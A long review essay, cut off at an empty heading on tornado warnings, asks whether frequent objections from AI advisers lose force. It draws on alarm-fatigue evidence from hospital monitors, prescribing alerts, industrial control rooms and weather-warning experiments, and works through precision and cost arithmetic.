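# Do frequent AI objections lose their force? Habituation, alarm fatigue and the value of scarce dissent

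## The question and the ideas it needs

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms that sound often. The best-known cases come from hospitals, where clinicians dismiss most warnings from prescribing software. Researchers have also looked for the pattern among plant operators, drivers, air traffic controllers and people browsing the web. AI systems that advise on decisions now raise a similar worry. They can easily object to any decision, and people may come to ignore frequent objections.

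The simplest case has one principal, the person or body that makes the decisions, and one AI adviser that comments on each decision. Suppose the principal is a purchasing manager who approves contracts. The adviser passes most contracts and objects to the rest. An objection is a statement that a decision is wrong or risky, given with a reason. The manager probably reads the first objection with care. Does the two-hundredth still make a bad contract less likely to go through, and if not, why not?

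Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give definitions that fit this question closely. They compare how well a decision turns out for people who have never had advice, newcomers who get it for the first time at this decision, and long-time users who have had it on every decision so far. The "immediate effect" is how much better newcomers do than people without advice. The "habituation effect" is how much better or worse long-time users do than newcomers, and the two add up to the total effect of having the adviser. If, for example, unadvised managers chose well 95% of the time, newcomers 98% and long-time users 96%, the immediate effect would be +3 points, the habituation effect −2 and the total effect +1. The term "habituation effect" is a little misleading, because it covers every change that comes with repeated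 use, including a growing tendency to agree with the algorithm whatever it recommends. The evidence is also thinner than one might expect, as only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use.

### The argument that objections will lose force

The worry rests on an argument with three premises:

1. AI objections will be frequent.
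2. People respond less to warnings that are frequent.
3. An objection works like a warning.

If all three hold, AI objections will lose force.

The premise about frequency looks the safest. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers submitted to the 2026 conference of AAAI, a large meeting for AI research, in less than a day and for under a dollar each. No group of human critics works that fast or for so little money. But low cost only makes frequent objection possible. Whoever sets up an adviser also sets its threshold, which is how probable or how serious a flaw must be before the adviser objects. An adviser with a high threshold will seldom object, even if each review costs little.

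Hospital and control-room alarms, tornado warnings and browser warnings test whether people respond less to warnings that are frequent. Human dissenters give reasons, as alarms do not, so their record bears on whether an objection works like a warning at all. In the Kenyan clinics, in code review and in the experiments with AI devil's advocates, an AI does the objecting, and those cases test the conclusion directly. (A separate claim, that dissent owes its force to being scarce, would lead to the same conclusion without any comparison to alarms.)

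The comparison between objections and warnings is probably the weakest part of the argument. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) already applies ideas from alarm research to AI code review, and reports part of the effect that those ideas predict. But an alarm is the same tone every time, whereas an objection has content, and the two-hundredth objection may concern something that none of the earlier ones touched. How much this difference protects objections from habituation depends on whether their content varies, because generic objections come close to repeating a single stimulus. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), peer reviewers who got AI comments on their draft reviews complained that the comments were generic, closer to a checklist than to a reading of the paper.

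### Three causes under one name

Alarm fatigue is an outcome, and the usual accounts of it mix several causes. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes busy workers who become desensitised to safety alerts. It attributes this to the sheer number of alerts and adds that most of them are clinically inconsequential. An adviser could have any one of these problems, desensitisation, number or irrelevance, without the others.

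Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, whether or not the stimulus is informative. *Habituation to pain* takes the standard definition from Rankin and colleagues (2009), which excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe habituation as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli, and point to evidence that it can be specific to the context where it develops. If that carries over to written objections, which is a guess, a manager who no longer notices the adviser's pop-up might still react to the same words in an email.

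The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to a warning because earlier warnings proved false. It depends on the principal finding out, or at least believing, that the earlier ones were false.

Overload is a drop in a person's response to warnings because more arrive than they have time or attention to weigh. It can happen even when every warning is correct.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, similarly distinguished overload from desensitisation, and found signs of overload but not of desensitisation in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. They counted uninformative alerts as part of overload, but for an AI adviser it is better to treat the two problems separately, because they need different remedies. The adviser needs to be right more often to counter the cry-wolf effect, for which only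 the number of mistaken objections matters. It has to object less, or more briefly, to reduce overload, even if that means dropping some correct objections. A change of presentation might be enough to counter habituation, as Ancker and colleagues note for desensitisation, and greater accuracy might do nothing.

### Precision, and when ignoring an adviser is reasonable

How much a principal should discount an adviser depends on the adviser's precision, which is the share of its objections that are correct. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all decisions that are in fact seriously flawed. Let *h* be the hit rate, the share of flawed decisions to which the adviser objects, and *f* the false-objection rate, the share of sound decisions to which it objects anyway. Then

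precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all decisions that draw a correct objection, and the denominator is the share that draw any objection.

Suppose the purchasing manager makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them flawed, and the adviser catches 45 of the 50. If it also objects to 10% of the 950 sound decisions, it makes 95 mistaken objections, so 45 of its 140 objections are correct, a precision of 32%. If it objects to only 2% of the sound decisions, it makes 19 mistaken objections, and its precision is 45/64, or 70%. Catching all 50 flaws would raise the 10% adviser's precision only from 32% to 34%, so nearly all the possible improvement would have to come from making fewer mistaken objections. After 200 objections, the manager with the 10% adviser has received about 135 mistaken ones, and the manager with the 2% adviser has received about 60, spread over more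 than twice as many decisions.

Precision also depends on how often the manager's decisions are flawed, which the adviser doesn't control. If the manager improves so that only 10 decisions in 1,000 are flawed, an adviser with the same 90% hit rate and 2% false-objection rate will make 9 correct objections and about 20 mistaken ones. Its precision drops from 70% to 31%. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about car collisions, which are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings.

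Suppose the manager cannot check an objection and must either obey it or ignore it. If a needless change and a flawed contract cost the same, ignoring all 140 objections from the 32% adviser gives the right result 95 times, and obeying them all gives it 45 times. Obeying is better only if a flawed contract costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a needless change. For the 70% adviser, the figure is about 0.4. So it can be reasonable to discount an unreliable adviser. A principal who ignores a reliable one, because the messages all look alike or there are too many to read, loses good advice. Both principals would have the same high rate of overrides, which are cases where someone dismisses a warning and goes ahead unchanged.

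People respond to precision, at least in the laboratory. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had students run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged bad containers of product. The alarm always had an 80% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate. The researchers varied only the base rate of bad containers, so precision ranged from 10% to 90%. When the students could not check an alarm, they ended up responding to about 16% of alarms at the lowest precision and almost all of them at 70% and above. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

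In the next step of that work, which matters more for AI advisers, students could look up the data behind an alarm, though this took time. The cry-wolf effect shrank greatly, and students usually checked alarms even when 90% were false. But when the researchers gave them another task as well, the students went back to ignoring most alarms when the share of false alarms was highest. An objection comes with a reason that a principal can often check, which suggests that mistaken objections should do less damage than mistaken alarms. But checking takes time, and a busy principal facing many objections may end up treating them like alarms that come with no reason.

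*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether people can tire of an adviser that is never wrong. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI's help. The AI advised one group on all eight decisions and withheld advice from the other group on two, picked at random. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned whether they or the AI had been right. On the last two decisions, where both groups got advice, people who rated themselves as financially expert accepted it 38% of the time under constant advice and 53% under selective advice. Everyone else accepted it slightly more often under constant advice (73%) than under selective advice (68%). When the self-rated experts had first chosen badly, their acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session under constant advice but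 held up under selective advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the mental effort of reconciling each recommendation with one's own view, which would make it a form of overload. The evidence for that mechanism is fairly weak. The experiment had only 115 self-rated experts, the decline within the constant-advice group narrowly missed statistical significance, and the measured path through effort accounts for about 2 percentage points of a 15-point difference. The soundness of the advice does not quite rule out the cry-wolf effect either, because someone confident in a good first choice may count it as a mistake when the AI steers them to an equally good alternative. However, the number of such disagreements did not predict how often the self-rated experts later accepted advice. The experiment does make it hard to maintain that only false objections cause fatigue, but it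 covers just eight decisions in about fifteen minutes, far fewer than two hundred objections.

### What it means for an objection to have force

A principal can notice an objection, weigh it (consider whether its reason holds), and change the decision because of it. People often quote studies that measure one of these as if they had measured another.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, and the doctors described failures at each point. Some alerts went unseen; one doctor called them "part of the furniture". The doctors clicked past others after glancing at the title or colour, without considering whether the warning applied to the patient. But they also found some of the alerts they dismissed quickly useful, because these had prompted them to consider something.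 An override rate does not capture this benefit, because it records only whether the decision changed. A doctor who thinks for five seconds and rightly carries on is counted the same as one who never read the alert.

The measures can give very different results, as the conference reviews show. Of the human reviewers and chairs who answered the survey by Biswas and colleagues, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, but only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Some of that gap may be sensible discounting, since respondents also rated the AI reviews as more prone than human ones to overemphasise minor issues. Reviewers may also simply disregard the AI, as one peer reviewer in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* admitted: "I do really check the AI feedback, but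 I just ignore it".

A changed decision isn't always a good result either. Newton and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors will accept highly precise AI alerts automatically, with as little thought as they now give to dismissing poor ones. A purchasing manager who obeys every objection from the 70% adviser stops 45 bad contracts and 19 good ones. Researchers can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether the manager can distinguish correct objections from mistaken ones. They have to score the final decisions, or count the responses to correct and mistaken objections separately.

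## Alarms in hospitals and industrial control rooms

Hospitals hold some of the largest records of how people respond to frequent warnings, because their computers log each warning and often what the clinician did next. The logs rarely show whether the warning was right, so researchers have had to check by rereading heart traces, filming patients' rooms or going through medical charts.

### Bedside monitors

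A bedside monitor triggers an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm looks abnormal or a vital sign crosses a set limit. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the 77 beds of five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over one month, about 2.56 million in total. Most appeared only as text on a screen, because the hospital reserved sound for alarms it considered clinically important, but 381,560 were audible. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about 16 an hour for a nurse with two patients.

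Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms against the stored traces and found that 88.8% were false. About two-thirds of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal quivering of the heart, were correct, but only 3% of those for one abnormally slow rhythm were. A single patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the electrode readings, set off 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

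Many of the correct alarms needed no response. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and treatment guidelines don't call for drugs unless it lasts at least 30 seconds. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device stopped each one, and only 12 lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

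Poor settings caused some of the excess alarms. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the default alarm limit of 130, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the accompanying rhythm alarm into a silent message.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. When a potentially critical alarm, such as one for low oxygen, went off with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They then compared these times by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. An alarm was non-actionable if it was false, or if it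 was correct but called for no treatment or consultation.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Minutes until nurses had answered half of the alarms | Minutes until they had answered three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
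| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the median wait for a response rose tenfold. On the general ward the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses got slower. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, a quarter of critical alarms there went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

These differences are large, but the study can't show that the earlier alarms caused them. The sample was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were, and the 16-minute figure is based on only 27 alarms. Nurses may also have good reason to respond slowly. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care were actionable, and only 1.0% on the ward. If a monitor has gone off 80 times because a baby keeps kicking, the nurse has learned that its alarms often don't need a response. That would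 be a cry-wolf effect confined to one patient and one shift, rather than habituation to alarms in general.

Other evidence also suggests that nurses are selective. In a later study, nurses had to guess which alarms would matter, and Bonafide said of them, "Their intuition was correct", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. Two commentators on that study still found the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital. In interviews for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, nurses described paying more attention to alarms from seriously ill patients. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital and found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If fatigue simply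 built up with exposure, one would expect a difference, though a survey this small could easily miss one.

### Prescribing alerts

Prescribing software resembles an AI adviser more closely than a heart monitor does, because its alerts come with a reason, such as a patient's allergy or a bad interaction between two drugs. Clinicians still dismiss most of these alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite published override rates of 49% to 96%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) puts the rate for drug-interaction alerts consistently above 90%.

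Ancker and colleagues tried to find out why, using three and a half years of records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians in the sample received about 1.27 million reminders, for instance that a vaccination was due, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Overall, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

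The researchers tested two rival explanations. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept a smaller share of alerts. If desensitisation, which is close to habituation, was the cause, clinicians should accept a new alert often at first and then less and less. The researchers couldn't check by hand which of more than a million alerts were informative, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A repeat was the same alert shown to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Roughly a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

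The results supported the overload explanation, at least for reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. Workload, measured in patients or visits per year, made no difference. Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern for repeats, partly because acceptance was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

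It is worth working out what a 30% drop per reminder implies. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders a visit and accepts 20% of them, which comes to 0.6 accepted reminders per visit. A clinician who sees four would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit. The fourth reminder adds nothing to the number that clinicians act on, and may even take a little away. This is about what one would expect if clinicians had a fixed amount of attention for reminders and more reminders just divided it up. (The median clinician in the study got 3.2 a visit, so the example is close to the real situation.)

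However, the study mostly compared clinicians with one another, rather than following the same clinician as reminders increased. Clinicians who get many reminders may have patients for whom a larger share of them are irrelevant, so they would accept a smaller share even if they weren't overloaded. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted *more* reminders, nearly twice as many for each additional drug alert, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take. If differences between patients can produce that result, they could also produce some of the 30%.

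The finding about repeats is also hard to attribute to a single cause. Ancker and colleagues count it as evidence of overload, because repeats are mostly uninformative and take effort to dismiss. But habituation would also weaken the response to the same message about the same patient. Or a clinician could have weighed the alert the first time, rejected it for a good reason, and seen no need to think again. The follow-up figures are at least consistent with this last explanation. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of repeated drug alerts when they had overridden the first one about that patient, and 58.4% when they had accepted it. For reminders, the figures were 87.9% and 51.9%. Whatever the reason, repeating a drug alert after a clinician had overridden it almost never worked.

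The test of desensitisation tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders that the network introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients. It probably declined because more and more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months and then slowly fell, and the other three had no clear pattern.

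This is evidence against the idea that clinicians habituate to each alert separately, but it comes from only six reminders. It is also weak evidence about whether clinicians had become habituated to reminders in general. The network used more than 90 different reminders each year, so clinicians had already seen thousands of others by the time a new one appeared, and they may already have been habituated. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, noting that the volume of alerts may have left little room for either effect to grow.

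Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about 4.6 times as often as physicians did after adjustment for their patients, although both rates were under 1%. Ancker and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. Similarly, in the personal-finance experiment, people who considered themselves expert accepted less of the AI's advice.

### Change over months and years

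Clinicians often describe something like habituation. The junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues recalled reading alerts properly at first, and some recalled feeling anxious about them. Later they dismissed alerts on sight, and one compared the process to "whack-a-mole". Some broke the habit when they changed roles or made a mistake but then returned to it, and one said, "After a while, you desensitize yourself again".

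Their accounts describe more than a loss of sensation, though. One doctor explained that after reading an alert once, "I just know that this is not relevant to me", even though the doctor would forget the names of the drugs in it by the next day. The doctor had judged a type of alert and was applying that judgment to new cases without checking. An AI adviser could run into the same problem if its objections fell into recognisable types. A manager who had rejected three objections about delivery dates might reject a fourth without considering it, even if it was important.

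The interviews also contain evidence against steady decline. More senior doctors reported less fatigue than they had felt as juniors, because they could work out the right response with less effort, though many of the doctors believed the opposite about their seniors. Some described fatigue as the effort of reading and interpreting alerts, which is closer to overload than to habituation.

The few studies that measured responses to alerts over time had mixed results. Ancker and colleagues describe a study by Embi and Leonard (2012) of alerts prompting doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. This is probably the best published evidence that people become desensitised to a single alert, but the rate could also have fallen because doctors had already dealt with their most suitable patients.

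In a larger and more recent study, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 993 doctors and 2.7 million prescribing alerts over the first 18 months of a new system at a Seoul hospital. The alerts appeared under the line where the doctor was typing the prescription, not in pop-ups, and the doctor could ignore them and carry on. Doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts overall, a low rate for the field. The rate began to climb after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

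Cha and colleagues suggest that doctors tired of the alerts after a year. But the number of alerts rose at about the same time as the override rate, and the doctors who received the most alerts showed the largest increases. The change could therefore be due to overload, or the extra alerts could have been less relevant than the earlier ones. The hospital's records don't show which overrides were appropriate.

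Evidence on the effect of alert volume is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship, across studies, between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden. They also cite a study of public-health messages in which the odds of remembering a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week. Hospitals use different software and count different things, so I expect comparisons of their override rates to miss a real effect fairly often.

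### Overrides that are correct

It can be reasonable to dismiss warnings that are mostly wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. Ancker and colleagues accept that many overrides are appropriate, because clinicians know things about the patient that aren't in the software's records. The researchers also decline to conclude that fewer overrides would mean fewer mistakes.

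The overrides may still do harm. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to act on a warning about as often as such warnings prove correct. Suppose 10 alerts in 100 are correct, and two doctors each override 90 of them. A doctor who accepts 10 at random will on average catch one real problem and make nine needless changes, while a doctor who reads all 100 and accepts the right 10 will catch every problem.

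Telling these doctors apart requires reviewing the cases. In one such review, cited by Ancker and colleagues, experts used patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time. This is better evidence of harm from frequent alerts than any override rate, because it concerns alerts that clinicians should have heeded. It also suggests overload, since the mistakes were linked to how many alerts clinicians faced at that moment.

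Ignoring alerts can lead to severe mistakes. In a case described on PSNet, a teenager in hospital received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the doctor who ordered it to "just ignore the alerts". That advice would have been right nearly every time. The case also shows that the habit of ignoring alerts can spread by word of mouth, so a new doctor can pick it up before receiving enough alerts to tire of them. Comparing newcomers with long-time users would then understate the effect of frequent alerts.

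### Control rooms

Industrial operators face a different pattern, in which alarms may be tolerable for months and then arrive by the hundred. The standard case is the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarises its official investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

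An electrical storm on the morning of 24 July disturbed several of the refinery's units. Staff shut down all but one of the cracking company's units and tried to keep that one running. Liquid hydrocarbon kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure-relief system and into the flare line, which normally carries waste gas away for burning and could not handle liquid. A pipe failed, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud ignited at a source about 110 metres away. The fires lasted until the evening of 26 July.

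HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says the operators had been dealing with a barrage of alarms for five hours. The full investigation report of 1997 found that in the last 11 minutes the two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on, or about one every two and a half seconds. They missed the fairly simple fact that liquid was going into a vessel and none was coming out. Their screens had no overview of the process that would have let them see this. HSE lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failures, alongside poor maintenance and a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed.

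The plant really was in trouble during those 11 minutes, so many of the alarms were presumably correct, but two people could not have read and understood them as fast as they arrived. This is enough to explain what happened, without habituation or the cry-wolf effect. Better precision would have helped only by reducing the number of alarms.

Operators at a gas plant in Australia had the more familiar kind of alarm fatigue. An explosion there in September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to HPOG, a human-factors group for the oil and gas industry, investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms. The plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

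The industry's response was to set limits on alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009. ABB, which makes control systems, lists three of the guide's targets:

- In steady running, an operator should get fewer than one alarm every ten minutes on average.
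- In the first ten minutes after a major upset, there should be fewer than ten.
- About 5% of alarms should have high priority and 15% medium priority.

Some sources give less strict limits. Emerson, another maker of control systems, gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term under EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and a related international standard. Guidance from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, uses more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", a rate too high for the operator to manage. The final rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times that threshold.

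These numbers come mostly from experience. Emerson notes that they reflect what companies on the drafting committees had found practical, and I know of no experiment that establishes 12 alarms an hour as a breaking point. The Australian case suggests that a rate target isn't enough. Operators there were ignoring alarms at an everyday rate only slightly above the manageable limit in the standards, which is 288 a day at 12 an hour. The intensive-care nurse with two patients is also not far above that limit, at about 16 alarms an hour.

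The other part of the response concerns what counts as an alarm. ISA-18.2, as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". HSE similarly holds that every alarm should be useful and relevant, and should have a defined response that operators have enough time to carry out. Under this rule, a correct signal that calls for no action is not an alarm, which would exclude most of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms in San Francisco.

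The rule is more useful for an AI adviser than the rate targets because it gives a reason for withholding an objection. An adviser could log that a contract's wording is slightly unusual, and object only when there is something for the manager to do about it. The rule doesn't settle how serious the problem must be before the adviser speaks up.

### Removing, ranking and enforcing alerts

Meeting the EEMUA 191 targets may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms*, and companies struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of the state of the plant. In hospitals, fear of liability is a further obstacle. PSNet reports that software developers have been reluctant to remove alerts in case a patient comes to harm without a warning. They are much less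 likely to be sued over an unnecessary alert. The makers of AI advisers may well face the same uneven legal risk.

When a hospital removes irrelevant alerts, its override rate can fall even if staff are no more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. The same doubling would occur if the pharmacists had been accepting 7 alerts in every 100 and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept 7 in 50, or 14%, without having changed their behaviour. The removal would still save time, but to show that it made pharmacists more attentive, researchers would have to find that they accepted more of the remaining alerts than before.

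*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres whose software drew on the same list of drug interactions. One centre showed every alert in the same way, while the other sorted them into three tiers by severity. The most severe alerts blocked the order, moderate ones interrupted the doctor with a prompt for a reason, and mild ones appeared as information only. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at the tiered centre and 10% at the other.

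Doctors complied with 100% of alerts about the most severe interactions when alerts were tiered, and 34% when they weren't. The 100% isn't evidence that doctors paid attention, because the software didn't let them override those alerts. The 34% is more informative, since it means that doctors who saw all alerts in one format overrode two-thirds of the most dangerous ones. Moderate alerts provide the best evidence for ranking, because doctors at both centres could override them. They complied with 29% of these with tiers and 10% without. The two centres may have differed in other ways, so tiers might not account for all of this large gap.

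Ranking alarms can also help even when none are removed. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a simulation in which each nurse received 30 alarms per session, only three of which mattered. With a wearable device that helped them sort the alarms, nurses responded to the important ones 148% faster overall. They still received all the unimportant alarms, so at least some of the usual delay came from having to work out which alarms mattered.

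The last option is to make an alert very hard to dismiss. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of such an alert with 1,981 clinicians. The alert came close to forbidding them from prescribing warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened 57.2% of the time with the alert and 13.5% of the time in the control group.

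The alert changed behaviour far more than ordinary alerts do, even among clinicians who were presumably used to dismissing them. But for some patients the combination was the right treatment, or at least better than going without one of the drugs. Four patients in the alert group had their treatment delayed, two for each drug, and the trial ended early because of these delays.

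## False tornado warnings and air traffic alerts

Hospital alarms tend to be frequent, repetitive and mostly false or irrelevant, so it is hard to tell which of these traits leads clinicians to ignore them. Tornado warnings come closer to isolating the cry-wolf effect, because they are mostly false but also rare. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed people in twelve southeastern US states whose counties had averaged about 12.6 tornado warnings over five years. Two or three warnings a year are too few to overload anyone, and they leave little opportunity for habituation. Air traffic controllers' alerts about possible collisions are also often false, but controllers can check them on a radar screen, much as a manager can check an adviser's reasons.

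### What people do with unreliable alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984), using experiments that started with a simple threat and built up to situations combining fear, protective behaviour and performance on a task. Weather researchers still cite the book for the idea that repeated false warnings make the public complacent.

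Later experiments measured how often people respond when they know roughly how reliable an alarm is. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The other 10% or so responded to every alarm or to none. Such extreme responses were more common in Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant.

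Matching sounds sensible, but it is almost never the best policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, and failing to take it before a real event costs *L*. Let *p* be the alarm's precision. Someone who responds to a fraction *r* of the alarms, picked at random, will on average pay

*rC* + (1 − *r*)*pL*

per alarm. This rises or falls in a straight line as *r* increases, so the cheapest policy is at one end or the other. It is best to respond to every alarm if *pL* is greater than *C*, and to none if it is smaller. With an alarm that is right 25% of the time, one should respond every time as long as the loss is more than four times the cost of the precaution.

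*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants played road managers who decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000. Over one set of 60 nights, a computer aid recommended salting on 42, and the temperature fell to freezing on 17 of those. Salting on all 42 nights would cost $42,000, and salting on none of them would cost $102,000 in penalties. Someone who followed the aid's advice only as often as it was right, by salting on 17 of the 42 nights at random, would pay about $78,000, because they would miss about ten freezes.

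Participants followed the aid's advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it. It made no difference when the experimenters explained how the aid worked and that following it would pay off in the long run.

People may match without thinking it is the best policy. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports experiments with money at stake in which people kept matching even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. Many of the matchers rated the better strategy as superior after reading a description of it. Matchers also scored lower on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. A manager who acts on a third of an adviser's objections because about a third have been right may therefore be following a habit, which a short explanation of its disadvantages might change.

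### Whether fewer false alarms would help

An obvious remedy for the cry-wolf effect is to raise the threshold for warnings. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a test of this in another version of the road-salting task, with 354 people in the analysis. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Different groups had aids with different thresholds, and half of the people with an aid also saw the probability of freezing each night.

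| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting (of 60) | False alarms | Freezes it caught (of 18) | Cost of always obeying | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 18 | $56,000 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 16 | $55,000 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 12 | $60,000 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 7 | $70,000 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

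The compliance score compares people's choices with those of a group that had no aid, and a score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer. Compliance also rose at first, but it disappeared at the highest threshold. The aid with the fewest false alarms also missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and LeClerc suspects the misses began to put people off. Following its advice also cost the most, at least $14,000 more than following the version with the most false alarms.

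Showing people the probability worked better than raising the threshold. Among people whose aid had the 20% threshold, seeing the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991 (the lowest possible was $920). Moving the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing the probability had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance. Lim and colleagues list this experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect. That seems too strong, since trust and compliance differed significantly across the four thresholds. But the range of false alarm rates was narrow, because even the best aid's recommendations to salt were false 53% of the time.

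### Tornado warnings

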